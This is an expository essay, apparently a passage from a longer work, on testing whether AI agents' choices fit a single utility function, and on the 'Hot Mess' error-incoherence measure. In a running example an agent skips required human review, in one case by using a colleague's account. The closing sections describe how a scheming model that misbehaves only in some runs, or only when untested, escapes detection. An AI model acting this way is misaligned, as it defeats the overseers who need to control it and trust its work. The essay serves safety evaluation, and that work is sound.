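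Testing whether the agent works towards its preferred job requires a separate experiment. She could give it an unrelated task and promise that, if the work is good, another run will spend an hour on either A or B. She should assign A or B at random, and judges should compare the work without knowing which job was at stake. She would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the 5 per cent significance level, a 55 per cent win rate for work done with the preferred job at stake. If the rate is near 50 per cent, the fitted utilities may still predict which job the agent picks, but she has no reason to expect it to do better work to get that job done.

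## Testing whether one ordering can explain the answers

The engineer's fitted function gives each job one utility and treats every choice against the resulting order as random error. If this is right, the maintenance agent's choice frequencies must follow certain patterns, which she can check for. A mismatch could mean that the errors are less simple than she assumed, that different answers follow different orderings, or that the agent has no consistent ordering at all. Psychologists have tried to distinguish between these explanations for people's choices since the 1960s.

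### Cycles in human choices

Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Some participants usually chose the larger prize when the chances were almost the same, but chose the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last. Their most common choices therefore formed a cycle.

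Such a cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time. Tversky took such violations as evidence of intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed this in 2011 because a mixture of consistent rankings can also violate the condition, as the population with three equally common rankings does. They re-examined Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Many of the data sets from experiments designed to produce intransitive choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings.

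*Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study also did not find his intransitive pattern. Some people's choices vary a lot without being intransitive. In an experiment reported in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022), participants made each of ten choices 15 times, in three categories (art, brands and gambles). Most participants, including everyone with ventromedial frontal damage, made choices that fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity.

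Rubinstein and Segal (2012) warn against treating a small number of cycles as proof of a fixed ordering with occasional errors, because random choices among three options are also mostly transitive.

### A stricter condition for one ordering

An agent that follows one ordering with simple errors should also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if it chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices.

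The condition holds because the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their utilities, and a larger gap never makes the better option less likely to be chosen. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. This argument works for any independent errors with the same distribution.

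Chawla and colleagues tested the condition on seven open-weight models. They used four tasks, each with 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs per task. In the two factual tasks, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, with characters from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, and labelled the options with random letters.

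Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by the average share of comparisons they won. Then, for every three items A, B and C, in ranked order, they measured how far A's win rate against C fell below the level that strong stochastic transitivity requires, which is the higher of A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent of the time, and A beats C only 75 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

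Limited data produce some shortfalls by luck. To estimate how many, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two items' average shares and never falls as that difference grows. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones.

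Pooling different prompts could have caused this, so they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of instructions and option order. The typical excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 (35B) on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 (7B) on moral dilemmas. All these tests were statistically significant, so differences in instructions and option order can't be the whole explanation. The smallest excesses may be unreliable, because an item's average share only approximates its utility.

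### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of orderings. In their model, each answer comes from one of up to five components, and every component has its own utility for each item. A component also has some probability of ignoring its utilities and tossing a fair coin. Without the coin toss, it follows Bradley–Terry:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)/(1 + exp(−(uₖ(A) − uₖ(B))))]

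Here πₖ is the share of answers that come from component k, αₖ is the probability that an answer from that component is a coin toss, and uₖ gives the component's utilities. The model draws a component separately for each comparison.

The fit produces an "effective" number of components, which takes their shares into account:

effective number = exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ)

Two equal components give exactly 2, while shares of 90 and 10 per cent give about 1.4. The estimates were:

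| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

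The range of the estimates matters more than their exact values. The procedure allows at most five components, and in simulations it became less accurate when the true number was five, so an estimate of 4.89 may indicate only that there are many components. Four of the 28 estimates also come from fits that failed the paper's convergence checks.

Eight of the 28 fits have an effective number of components of 1.00. The mixture fitted to Gemma 4's answers on moral dilemmas uses only one component, yet those answers still violate strong stochastic transitivity by 3.3 points more than expected by chance. The same is true of OLMo 3's answers on half-lives, where the excess is 7.7 points. The fitted mixtures don't explain the violations in these cases.

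A model with several components also doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. On city populations, two of DeepSeek-R1's components rank Denver third among the 50 cities, while its largest component ranks it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Population is a matter of fact, so these conflicting rankings don't show conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", and something similar could happen on a moral question if a model sometimes misread one of the characters.

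People's Moral Machine answers are an example of genuine disagreement. Answers in one component, with a 59 per cent share, tend to favour protecting children and pregnant women, while those in another, with a 26 per cent share, tend to favour protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ordering agrees fairly well with the larger human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

To check that the extra components weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most combinations, the mixture predicted choice frequencies at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to fits that are close to a single component,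 but their own estimates don't support this well, since OLMo 3 has 3.49 components for jokes and 4.86 for cities.

Better prediction doesn't prove that the mixture's components exist inside the model. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture from errors that are correlated between items. Such errors could explain why the maintenance agent picked A+ over A in 98 runs out of 100 but A+ over B in only 55, although A and B were tied. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require at least 98 per cent for A+ over B, but neither correlated errors nor a preferential gap involves a second ordering.

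### Errors of unequal size

Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, in which the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, but it can fail when some options have larger errors than others.

Suppose that the agent's three jobs have these utilities, with independent normal errors:

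| Job | Mean utility | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 |

The choice probabilities follow from Thurstone's formula:

P(A over B) = Φ(0.1/√(3² + 0.1²)) ≈ 51 per cent

P(B over C) = Φ(0.9/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) > 99.99 per cent

P(A over C) = Φ(1/√(3² + 0.1²)) ≈ 63 per cent

Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The actual rate is about 37 points lower, even though every job has one fixed mean utility and the errors are independent, because the agent is much less consistent about the value of A than about the value of the other two jobs.

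This matters for the utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their version of Thurstone's model gives every outcome its own variance. Chawla and colleagues describe that version as having identically distributed errors, but it would fit the three jobs perfectly. The test by Chawla and colleagues is evidence against Bradley–Terry and against Thurstone's model with equal variances, but it does not by itself rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used.

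A majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time, would rule out a single ordering with normally distributed errors. With such errors, the option with the higher mean utility wins more than half the time, however large the errors are and even if they are correlated. A cycle would therefore require A's mean to be higher than itself.

Some unusual errors can still produce a cycle. Suppose that at each choice the utility of A is 2, 4 or 9, the utility of B is 1, 6 or 8, and the utility of C is 3, 5 or 7, with each value equally likely and all drawn independently. Every job has a mean utility of 5, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. This explanation is possible, but it requires more assumptions than errors of different sizes, because the errors must have a different shape for each job.

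The triangle inequality holds for any errors in how the agent values each option, whatever their size or distribution, because the agent still ranks the options at every choice. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that neither this condition nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The population with three equal groups satisfies only the triangle inequality, because its majority choices form a cycle. An agent that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C 60 per cent of the time, satisfies only weak stochastic transitivity. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) used both criteria to reclassify the study's participants.

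| Pattern in the true choice frequencies | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity fails | One ordering with independent errors that all follow the same distribution |
| Weak stochastic transitivity fails | One ordering with normal errors of any size, correlated or not |
| The triangle inequality fails | Every mixture of orderings, unless each question adds errors of its own |

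All three patterns concern the true frequencies, which can differ from those observed in a sample. If an agent is exactly indifferent between three options, the observed majorities will form a cycle about a quarter of the time, however many answers the engineer collects. A set of 50 items contains 19,600 groups of three, so a few cycles among near-ties are very weak evidence against a single ordering.

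Chawla and colleagues give one example that looks more serious. GPT-OSS tends to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tends to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. However, their results table reports shortfalls in strong stochastic transitivity and another measure of cyclical patterns, and doesn't count majority cycles, so it is unclear how many of the violations would also be evidence against a model with unequal variances.

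### How a wrong model can predict well

Mazeika and colleagues found that one utility function predicted most held-out choices. This is compatible with the finding that one ordering can't explain the answers, because held-out accuracy depends only on which option the agent chooses more often.

Suppose an agent picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and A over C 60 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first two pairs predicts that the agent picks A over C 99 per cent of the time. This is 39 points too high, but the prediction still counts as correct if it is scored only on which option the agent picks more often. The order A-B-C also matches the majority choice in every pair, even though strong stochastic transitivity would require the agent to pick A over C at least 90 per cent of the time, 30 points more than it does.

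A statistical test can also reject a model that is wrong by a trivial amount. Qwen 3.6's excess shortfall of 0.02 points on cities was statistically significant, but it would be too small to matter for almost any practical prediction. The size of the violation therefore matters, as well as its significance, when judging whether a single utility function is useful.

A pass can mislead her too. Suppose that 60 per cent of runs follow the order A-B-C and 40 per cent follow C-B-A. Every pair then splits 60 to 40, so strong stochastic transitivity holds and the order A-B-C predicts every majority. But that order is wrong about every choice in 40 per cent of the runs. Only repeated or copied questions within runs would reveal this.

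### When the question asks for a price

Choices reveal utilities only indirectly, through how often a model picks each option. Asking for an amount of money gives a number directly, and averaging the numbers removes most of the random variation. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used this approach with six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave each model a short description of a customer's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels and asked two kinds of question. In the first, the model stated the most the customer would pay for an item. In the second, it was given two items with their prices and stated how much one price would have to change to make the offers equally good.

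A model's answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model says that the customer would pay up to $300 for flight X and $360 for flight Y. If X costs $250 and Y costs $280, the customer gains $50 from X and $80 from Y, so the model should say that the two offers would be equally good if Y cost $30 more. This calculation assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which ignores things like a tight budget. Ford and colleagues otherwise let each item have any value.

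Each model answered 300 questions, 15 times each in separate calls. Item values were then fitted as closely as possible to the average answers, separately for nine groups of questions, three in each domain. For five of the models, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups to within sampling error. For Qwen 3.6 (27B), four of the nine groups could not be fitted this closely.

The average errors were between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels. The hotel questions were designed differently, with only three rooms at several prices, so the larger errors don't show that models understand hotels less well.

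Answers to the two kinds of question differed by a statistically significant amount in 42 to 88 per cent of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 12.5 per cent, the answers clearly favoured different offers, so a shopping assistant would recommend a different hotel or flight depending on how its designers had phrased the question.

A mixture of orderings can't explain these answers. If each run used its own consistent dollar value for each item, and the mix of runs were the same for both kinds of question, the average answers would exactly fit the average of the runs' values, because the answers involve only adding and subtracting those values. They don't fit, so the wording of the question must change either the values or the mix. But the models were estimating a customer's preferences, not acting on their own. They may also be bad at answering an unusual question about price changes,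 so these results are weaker evidence of what a model values than of what it can calculate.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

People show a similar conflict between choosing and pricing. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher selling price on the gamble they rejected. For example, someone might choose a 90 per cent chance of $10 over a 30 per cent chance of $30, and then ask for more money to sell the $30 gamble than the $10 one.

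A preregistered experiment repeated this with four language models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 25,920 separate calls, 28 pairs of gambles of this type, and the lowest and highest reasoning settings for each model. Because no call could see another's answer, the experiment compared frequencies. If q is how often a model chooses the safer gamble and r is how often it prices that gamble higher, the rate of disagreement between an independent choice and an independent pair of prices is:

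q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

With q = 0.8 and r = 0.35, this comes to 59 per cent. In the main format, the average rate was 48.4 per cent at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest.

These rates alone prove little, because a model that chose and priced completely at random would have a rate of 50 per cent. The direction of the disagreement is more informative. At the highest settings, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 25.4 per cent of the combinations, and did the reverse in only 5.3 per cent. The difference is q − r, so on average the models chose the safer gamble about 20 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the lowest settings, the difference was about 29 points. Random variation would tend to cancel out in this average.

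If each run had drawn one ordering and used it for both choosing and pricing, q and r would be equal. A fixed mixture of orderings therefore can't explain the difference, just as it can't explain the results of Ford and colleagues. The prompts might still lead the models to draw different orderings, for example by directing attention to the chance of winning in one case and to the size of the prize in the other. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the original human experiments. Asking both questions in copies of the same run would help separate these possibilities.

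The models rarely gave inconsistent answers when one gamble was plainly better than the other. They can evidently compare gambles, but how they weigh the chance of winning against the size of the prize depends on the question.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four VNM axioms directly. Each question allowed the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent".

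- Completeness: they asked each question twice with the options swapped. A model passed if it picked the same option both times, and failed if it couldn't decide or if its choice depended on the order.
- Transitivity: they asked about all three pairs in sets of three options, such as telling a lie that saves someone's life, telling the truth and causing a death, or staying silent and causing a death. A cycle counted as a failure.
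- Continuity: they offered $20 for certain or a lottery between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. A model passed if it switched between the two options only once.
- Independence: they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the model's choice stayed the same.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across several families and sizes. Steering the models towards emotions such as fear or anger reduced their scores slightly. This suggests that some violations come from answering without calculating and are not stable features of a model's values.

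The scores are less informative about a sampled agent because Tak and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which hides any 70 to 30 split between answers. The prompts for continuity and independence also instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and does the arithmetic correctly will pass both tests, whatever it would prefer without the instruction.

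An agent can also pass the continuity test without satisfying continuity. Suppose an agent refuses any risk of ending up with $10, however small. It takes the $20 at every tested probability of winning $30 up to 95 per cent, and switches only when the $30 is certain. It passes because it switches only once, although no gamble between $30 and $10 is exactly as good to it as $20. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, continuity conditions have no content for a finite set of options, so no finite list of questions can test them fully.

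Other experiments in the same paper did not specify a goal. Qwen3 (4B) tended to maximise expected money when it could reason, but it strongly preferred known probabilities to unknown ones. When Tak and colleagues asked several models to price everyday objects such as a mug, the models gave lower selling prices than buying prices, the opposite of what people usually do. An agent that will pay up to $12 for a mug and sell it for as little as $8 can lose $4 every time somebody sells it a mug and buys it back.

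### Measuring the size of a violation

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show an engineer whether an agent that fails is almost consistent. Andrews collects continuous measures of consistency from economics. They are based on theorems stating that a set of choices satisfies a condition if and only if some utility function explains them. If an agent's choices satisfy the condition, no other test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent with utility maximisation.

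The best-known condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which applies when an agent divides a budget between goods at different prices. If the agent picks bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, it reveals a preference for A over B. GARP says that if a chain of such preferences leads from A to bundle C, the agent never picks C when A is strictly cheaper.

For the maintenance agent, the budget could be 100 minutes and the prices could be the time each job takes:

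| Question | Minutes per bug fix | Minutes per test | Agent's choice | Time the other choice would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 4 fixes and 2 tests | 80 minutes |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 fixes and 4 tests | 80 minutes |

Each time, the agent could have chosen what it chose the other time, with 20 minutes to spare. The answers violate GARP, so no utility function that values extra fixes and tests can explain them.

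The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the contradiction is. It is the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget in these comparisons without leaving a contradiction. Here the index is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears once we no longer count an 80-minute bundle as clearly within budget. Fully consistent choices have an index of 1, but in special cases with exact ties, choices that violate GARP can too. Money-pump indices avoid this problem by estimating how much an adversary could extract from the agent, but they can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly.

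Andrews proposes these measures but reports no new experiments with them. He cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 had an average CCEI above 0.997 in four types of decision, higher than people in comparable experiments. That study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a fairly careless chooser could also have scored well. He also cites later work in which assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made it substantially less consistent.

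A related test covers beliefs and values together. The agent divides money between variously priced claims, each of which pays out in one possible state of the world. The test checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function with diminishing returns could explain all the agent's choices. Andrews gives a continuous measure for this test too, but notes that nobody appears to have applied a test of this kind to language models.

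All of these measures assume that one decision-maker made every choice in the data, so Andrews recommends keeping the model in one fixed role within each batch of questions. This may not be enough for a sampled agent. If the two answers in the table came from separate runs, one run might have given more weight to bugs and the other to tests. Each run could be perfectly consistent on its own, and the index of 0.8 would describe only the pooled data. The engineer should therefore calculate the index within runs first, asking the budget questions in copies of the same context.

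## Choosing what to model in a safety analysis

Suppose the engineer now has to decide whether to let the maintenance agent work on live projects. She is particularly worried that it might publish code without the human review her company requires. To predict whether it would, she could model a single run, a character that the prompt brings out, the agent's policy, or the whole population of runs.

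### Four objects and the question each answers

| Object | Question | Evidence | What a utility function could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | Will it carry a harmful plan through? | Choices in copies of the run's context, some with an obstacle | What the run does if its first attempt fails |
| A prompted character | How does the agent behave in this role? | Runs with prompts that bring out the role | What the character does in a new situation |
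| The policy | How often does harm occur in this context? | The share of many runs in which it occurs | An estimate for contexts that nobody has sampled |
| The population of runs | Will harm occur at least once, and will runs act together? | Runs that share inputs or can affect each other | Whether runs gain from each other's success |

Suppose in one run the agent tries to publish without review. It may have misread its instructions, or it may have settled on getting the code out today. To find out which, the engineer can rerun the agent from the context just before the attempt, with the publishing command blocked. If the agent misread its instructions, it will probably stop or ask for help, but if it is set on publishing today, it will look for another way, such as using a colleague's account. A per-run utility function that ranks "published today" above "reviewed" predicts that the agent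 will look for workarounds, including ones the engineer hasn't thought of.

A character can appear in many runs, and a rare one can cause most of the harm. Suppose that in 98 per cent of runs the agent writes like a careful colleague and publishes without review 0.01 per cent of the time. In the other 2 per cent it writes like somebody desperate to meet a deadline and does so 5 per cent of the time. The overall rate is:

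0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.11 per cent

The desperate character causes about 91 per cent of these cases. A utility function fitted to all the runs would mostly describe the careful colleague. One fitted to the desperate character might predict what that character does on another project, but not how often the character appears, because that depends on the policy.

If the engineer can reproduce a context, she can estimate how often the agent causes harm in it by running the agent many times and counting. If the agent never publishes without review in 3,000 independent runs, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A utility function adds little in such cases, but it is useful for situations that are too dangerous to stage, too numerous to test or yet to arise. Even then, she still needs to check it against the agent's actions, because utilities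 fitted to models predicted what they advised much better than how much effort they made.

Whether runs in a population have reason to help each other depends on whose success the utility function values. Two runs have little reason to help each other if each one's function values the success of its own task, unless they can trade favours, but they do have a reason if both functions value publishing the same code. An engineer who tests each run alone could see the same choice frequencies in both cases.

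### Transition probabilities instead of utilities

Nottingham would describe the policy directly, using the probabilities that a language model in a given state will move to each possible next state. Such a system is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. She thinks these probabilities describe the model's behaviour better than a utility function does, mainly because models still vary after an experimenter has fixed the prompt and settings, and because their choices in different states can seem to conflict, across more states than anyone could list.

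If a state is the model's whole context, the Markov description is correct but adds nothing to the idea of a policy. It becomes more useful when the engineer groups many contexts into a few states. Suppose that the agent has finished some code and the reviewer hasn't replied. At each step, it waits with probability 0.90, asks somebody else for help with probability 0.08, or publishes without review with probability 0.02. Asking or publishing ends the episode. The chance that the agent eventually publishes without review is:

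0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20 per cent

The chance that it does so within ten steps is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 13 per cent

The engineer can therefore predict the outcome of long runs from measurements of single steps, without any view about what the agent wants.

Suppose that the agent works at night, when there is nobody else to ask. The engineer has never observed this state, so her chain has no probabilities for it. She could assume that waiting and publishing keep their old ratio of 0.90 to 0.02, as Luce's condition implies. The chance of publishing within ten steps would then rise to about 20 per cent, but this prediction depends on an added assumption that nothing in the chain supports.

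A utility function gives a different prediction. If the agent would rather leave the code unpublished than skip the review, it should keep waiting. If it asked for help only because that was the best way to get the code published, it may now skip the review in nearly every run. The engineer could simulate a few nights in a test environment to see which prediction best matches what the agent does.

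Grouping contexts also discards any intention the agent has formed earlier in the run. The 2 per cent chance at the first step might be an average over two kinds of run. In a tenth of runs, the agent intends to publish without review and does so with probability 0.2 at each step, and in the rest it never does. At most 10 per cent of runs can then include publication without review, but the chain predicts 20 per cent. The engineer could fix this by adding the agent's intention to the state, but her chain would then contain something close to a goal.

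Utility functions can also fail in new contexts. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, points out that simple stimulus-response behaviour looks goal-directed only in a narrow set of contexts. A thermostat, for example, seems to aim for a warm room, but if somebody holds a candle under its sensor, it turns the heating off and the room gets cold. Using either a Markov chain or a utility function in a new context requires assuming that part of the model stays the same, namely the probabilities in the chain or the values in the utility function.

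Nottingham still wants "near-guarantees" about what a model will do with the inputs it will receive. She thinks these are easiest to get if the inputs stay within a tightly restricted space that expands very gradually. She cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls a system "practically aligned" if it doesn't misbehave on any input it actually receives. He calls it "fully aligned" if the same is true for any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe.

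Restricting the inputs makes testing possible, but testing can still take many runs. If the maintenance agent faces 200 kinds of situation and each is tested 3,000 times, the total is 600,000 runs. The restriction must also cover everything that enters the context later, including web pages, error messages and the agent's own output. An agent that reads the open internet doesn't have a restricted set of inputs, however short its instructions are. An attacker can also search for inputs that the engineer didn't test.

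A reader replying on Nottingham's page agrees that language models don't take the best available actions to maximise a reward. The reader attributes this to the training data, rather than to nondeterminism or the number of states, because models learn from random text and tiny snippets of agents acting rather than from the full action sequences of a rational agent. The reader thinks that models trained on such sequences would probably become deterministic, except perhaps in games that call for randomness.

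The reply is right that nondeterminism is compatible with having a utility function, because an agent can draw a utility function at random and then follow it, and in matching pennies the best policy is random. The claim about training data is harder to assess. It applies better to a model that has only learned to predict text than to one that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Nottingham's argument from context is stronger, since the shifting rankings of countries show that a model's preferences don't always carry over between contexts.

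### Whether errors repeat across runs

Another way to study a policy is to check whether it fails the same way every time. A model that makes the same mistake in every run might be pursuing the wrong goal, but a single wrong goal is a less natural explanation for mistakes that vary between runs.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting each model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual answers spread around that average. Then:

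error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The totals cover all the questions in a set. Error-incoherence is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answers every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between samples. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and sampled from it repeatedly.

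The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about matters such as self-preservation. Each question was usually sampled at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompt used ten different sets of example questions, with three samples for each set, so part of the measured variance comes from different contexts rather than from repeated draws in the same one.

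Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and found higher error-incoherence, meaning less consistent errors, on questions with longer reasoning. In the programming tasks, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. This comparison is better, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors. For some questions, a short argument may support only one answer, while long arguments can support several. Raising the reasoning budget through the developer's settings slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

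The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches step by step for a mathematical function's lowest point. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance.

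Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed about the same. If bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.18, averaging ten answers reduces variance to 0.018 and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 90 to about 47 per cent. Averaging can't be used for an action such as publishing code, which takes effect the first time it succeeds.

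The paper also includes an older survey by Sohl-Dickstein, one of its co-authors, who proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. One group of scientists he knew ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence. Another group ranked them by coherence, which included how well "a single fixed utility function" could explain their behaviour. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. He described this as a pilot study of subjective judgements by a small group of similar people, and noted that the raters often disagreed about coherence.

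Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model consistently pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They say this makes it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training reward. They acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

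### Objections to the measure

RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the paper switches between this technical measure and the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 100 per cent, but it may still be able to pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. RobertM also argues that the small imitation models have bias because they lack ability, which is different from a tendency to pursue the wrong goal.

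RobertM thinks the paper emphasises its results on model size selectively, because consistency stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. According to a reply from the paper's side, this depends on how the experiments are weighed, since errors become less consistent as intelligence increases in two of the three settings in a summary figure. But one of those settings is the survey and the other is the experiment with very small models. The third, which tested actual language models, gave a mixed result. The evidence on size is therefore weak in either direction, and the evidence on reasoning length is much stronger.

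A commenter adds that even the result for reasoning length may be unsurprising. Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the share of error due to variance will rise unless deliberate misbehaviour rises too.

Another reply from the paper's side accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion and proposes "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract that RobertM quoted had "incoherence". The reply also distinguishes consistency across samples from whether the errors within one transcript are consistent with each other. This matters for a safety analysis because a measure across samples describes the policy, while whether a harmful plan succeeds depends on what happens in a single run.

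### A wrong goal in a tenth of runs

Suppose the maintenance agent competently pursues the same wrong goal from start to finish in 10 per cent of its runs and behaves correctly in the rest. From each run, the engineer records one choice between a correct action and a harmful one. She can measure the error with the Brier score, one of the measures that Hägele and colleagues used. It adds up the squared differences between the agent's answer and the correct answer.

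If we write the correct action as (1, 0) and the harmful one as (0, 1), a harmful run has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2, and a correct run has an error of 0. The average answer is (0.9, 0.1). Then:

error = 0.1 × 2 = 0.20

bias² = (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02

variance = 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18

error-incoherence = 0.18 / 0.20 = 90 per cent

More generally, if a share q of runs choose the same wrong action and the rest choose correctly, the error is 2q and bias² is 2q². Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − q, so the errors look less coherent when the wrong goal is rarer. If one run in a thousand has the wrong goal, error-incoherence is 99.9 per cent, however consistently that run pursues it.

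The measure also hardly distinguishes a shared wrong goal from scattered mistakes:

| Behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs choose the same wrong action | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 90% |
| 10% of runs divide equally among three wrong actions | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 93% |
| Every run chooses the same wrong action | 2.00 | 2.000 | 0 | 0% |

Recording more choices from each run doesn't help if the engineer calculates error-incoherence separately for each choice. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps. In one population, a tenth of runs take all five steps and the rest take none. In another, every run has an independent 10 per cent chance of taking each step. Error-incoherence is 90 per cent at every step in both populations, but the plan succeeds in 10 per cent of runs in the first and 0.001 per cent in the second. To tell the populations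 apart, the engineer has to look at which harmful steps occur in the same run.

One reply to RobertM's post says that a deceptive schemer, a model that hides a harmful goal, "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it consistently achieves the wrong outcome. This is true if the model schemes in every run. If it schemes in only a tenth of runs, variance dominates, even though it pursues the harmful goal consistently within each of those runs. If it behaves well whenever somebody tests it, there may be no errors to analyse.

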